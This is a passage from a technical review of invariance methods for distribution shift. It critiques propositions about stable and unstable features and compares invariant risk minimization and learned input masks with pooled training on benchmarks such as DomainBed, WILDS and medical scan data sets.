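Two propositions support the design. One states that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way can't ignore the stable features. The other states that in every environment, the best predictor with access to both kinds of feature beats the best predictor with access to the stable ones alone:

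H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s),

where X_s denotes the stable features, X_u the unstable ones, and H is the lowest achievable loss, as before. This follows from the assumption that the unstable features always add some information about the target.

However, the best predictor in the second proposition can differ between environments. In the cow example, the best predictor for the country where the background is right 10% of the time gives the background a weight of −2.20 and is right 90% of the time. A predictor trained on the same features in the other two countries gives it a weight of +1.73 and is right 10% of the time in this country. The proposition is correct, but it doesn't show that a single trained predictor gains from unstable features when their links to the label reverse.

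The other proposition is also weaker than it may seem, because a model can use the stable features and still rely too much on the unstable ones. In the cow example, hiding cues at random doesn't change the predictor that training finds. The weights of 1.10 and 1.73 are the best ones whether both cues are visible or only one is, so the model still follows the background whenever the cues disagree.

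Diaz and colleagues nevertheless report strong gains on real scans, including scans of a different type from those used in training. This is reasonable evidence that combining the two kinds of feature works for medical images, but not that it works when someone has deliberately reversed the links, as in the tests on text. A designer who expects such reversals has more reason to close the gate.

### Against well-tuned pooled training

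Invariance methods have a weaker record when the shifts occur naturally. The best-known comparison is DomainBed, which Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2020. Choraria and colleagues summarize it as showing that carefully tuned pooled training often outperformed methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimization. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, invariance methods also had no consistent advantage over standard training on the 2021 WILDS benchmark, which includes text. Dulce Rubio and colleagues cite a 2022 study with the same conclusion for images, and add that the ranking of methods changes with the type of data.

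The half-point gain that Wong and colleagues reported on real images in 2024 fits the same pattern.

The choice of environments is one likely reason for the contrast with the results on text. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Yana Dranker and others on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Invariant risk minimization helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The genres may not have differed enough in how common that bias was.

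Pooled training is sometimes easy to beat. On the six medical data sets of Diaz and colleagues, its average rank was 8.0, one of the worst, while a method that passes the training images through random filters averaged 2.5. For scans of a new type in one data set, this method raised the overlap between predicted and correct outlines from 57.4% to 66.5%. The method needs no environment labels and removes no features.

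All of these comparisons concern training methods in general and provide almost no evidence about learned input masks. Of the masks in this section, only the one in *EXPOSE* was compared directly with the same model unmasked. It improved results on unseen scans by 1.29 points, but this gain depended on a mask size that one would not have chosen from the training domains. None of these studies includes a comparable test on natural images, text or field data for a mask guided by weight variance.
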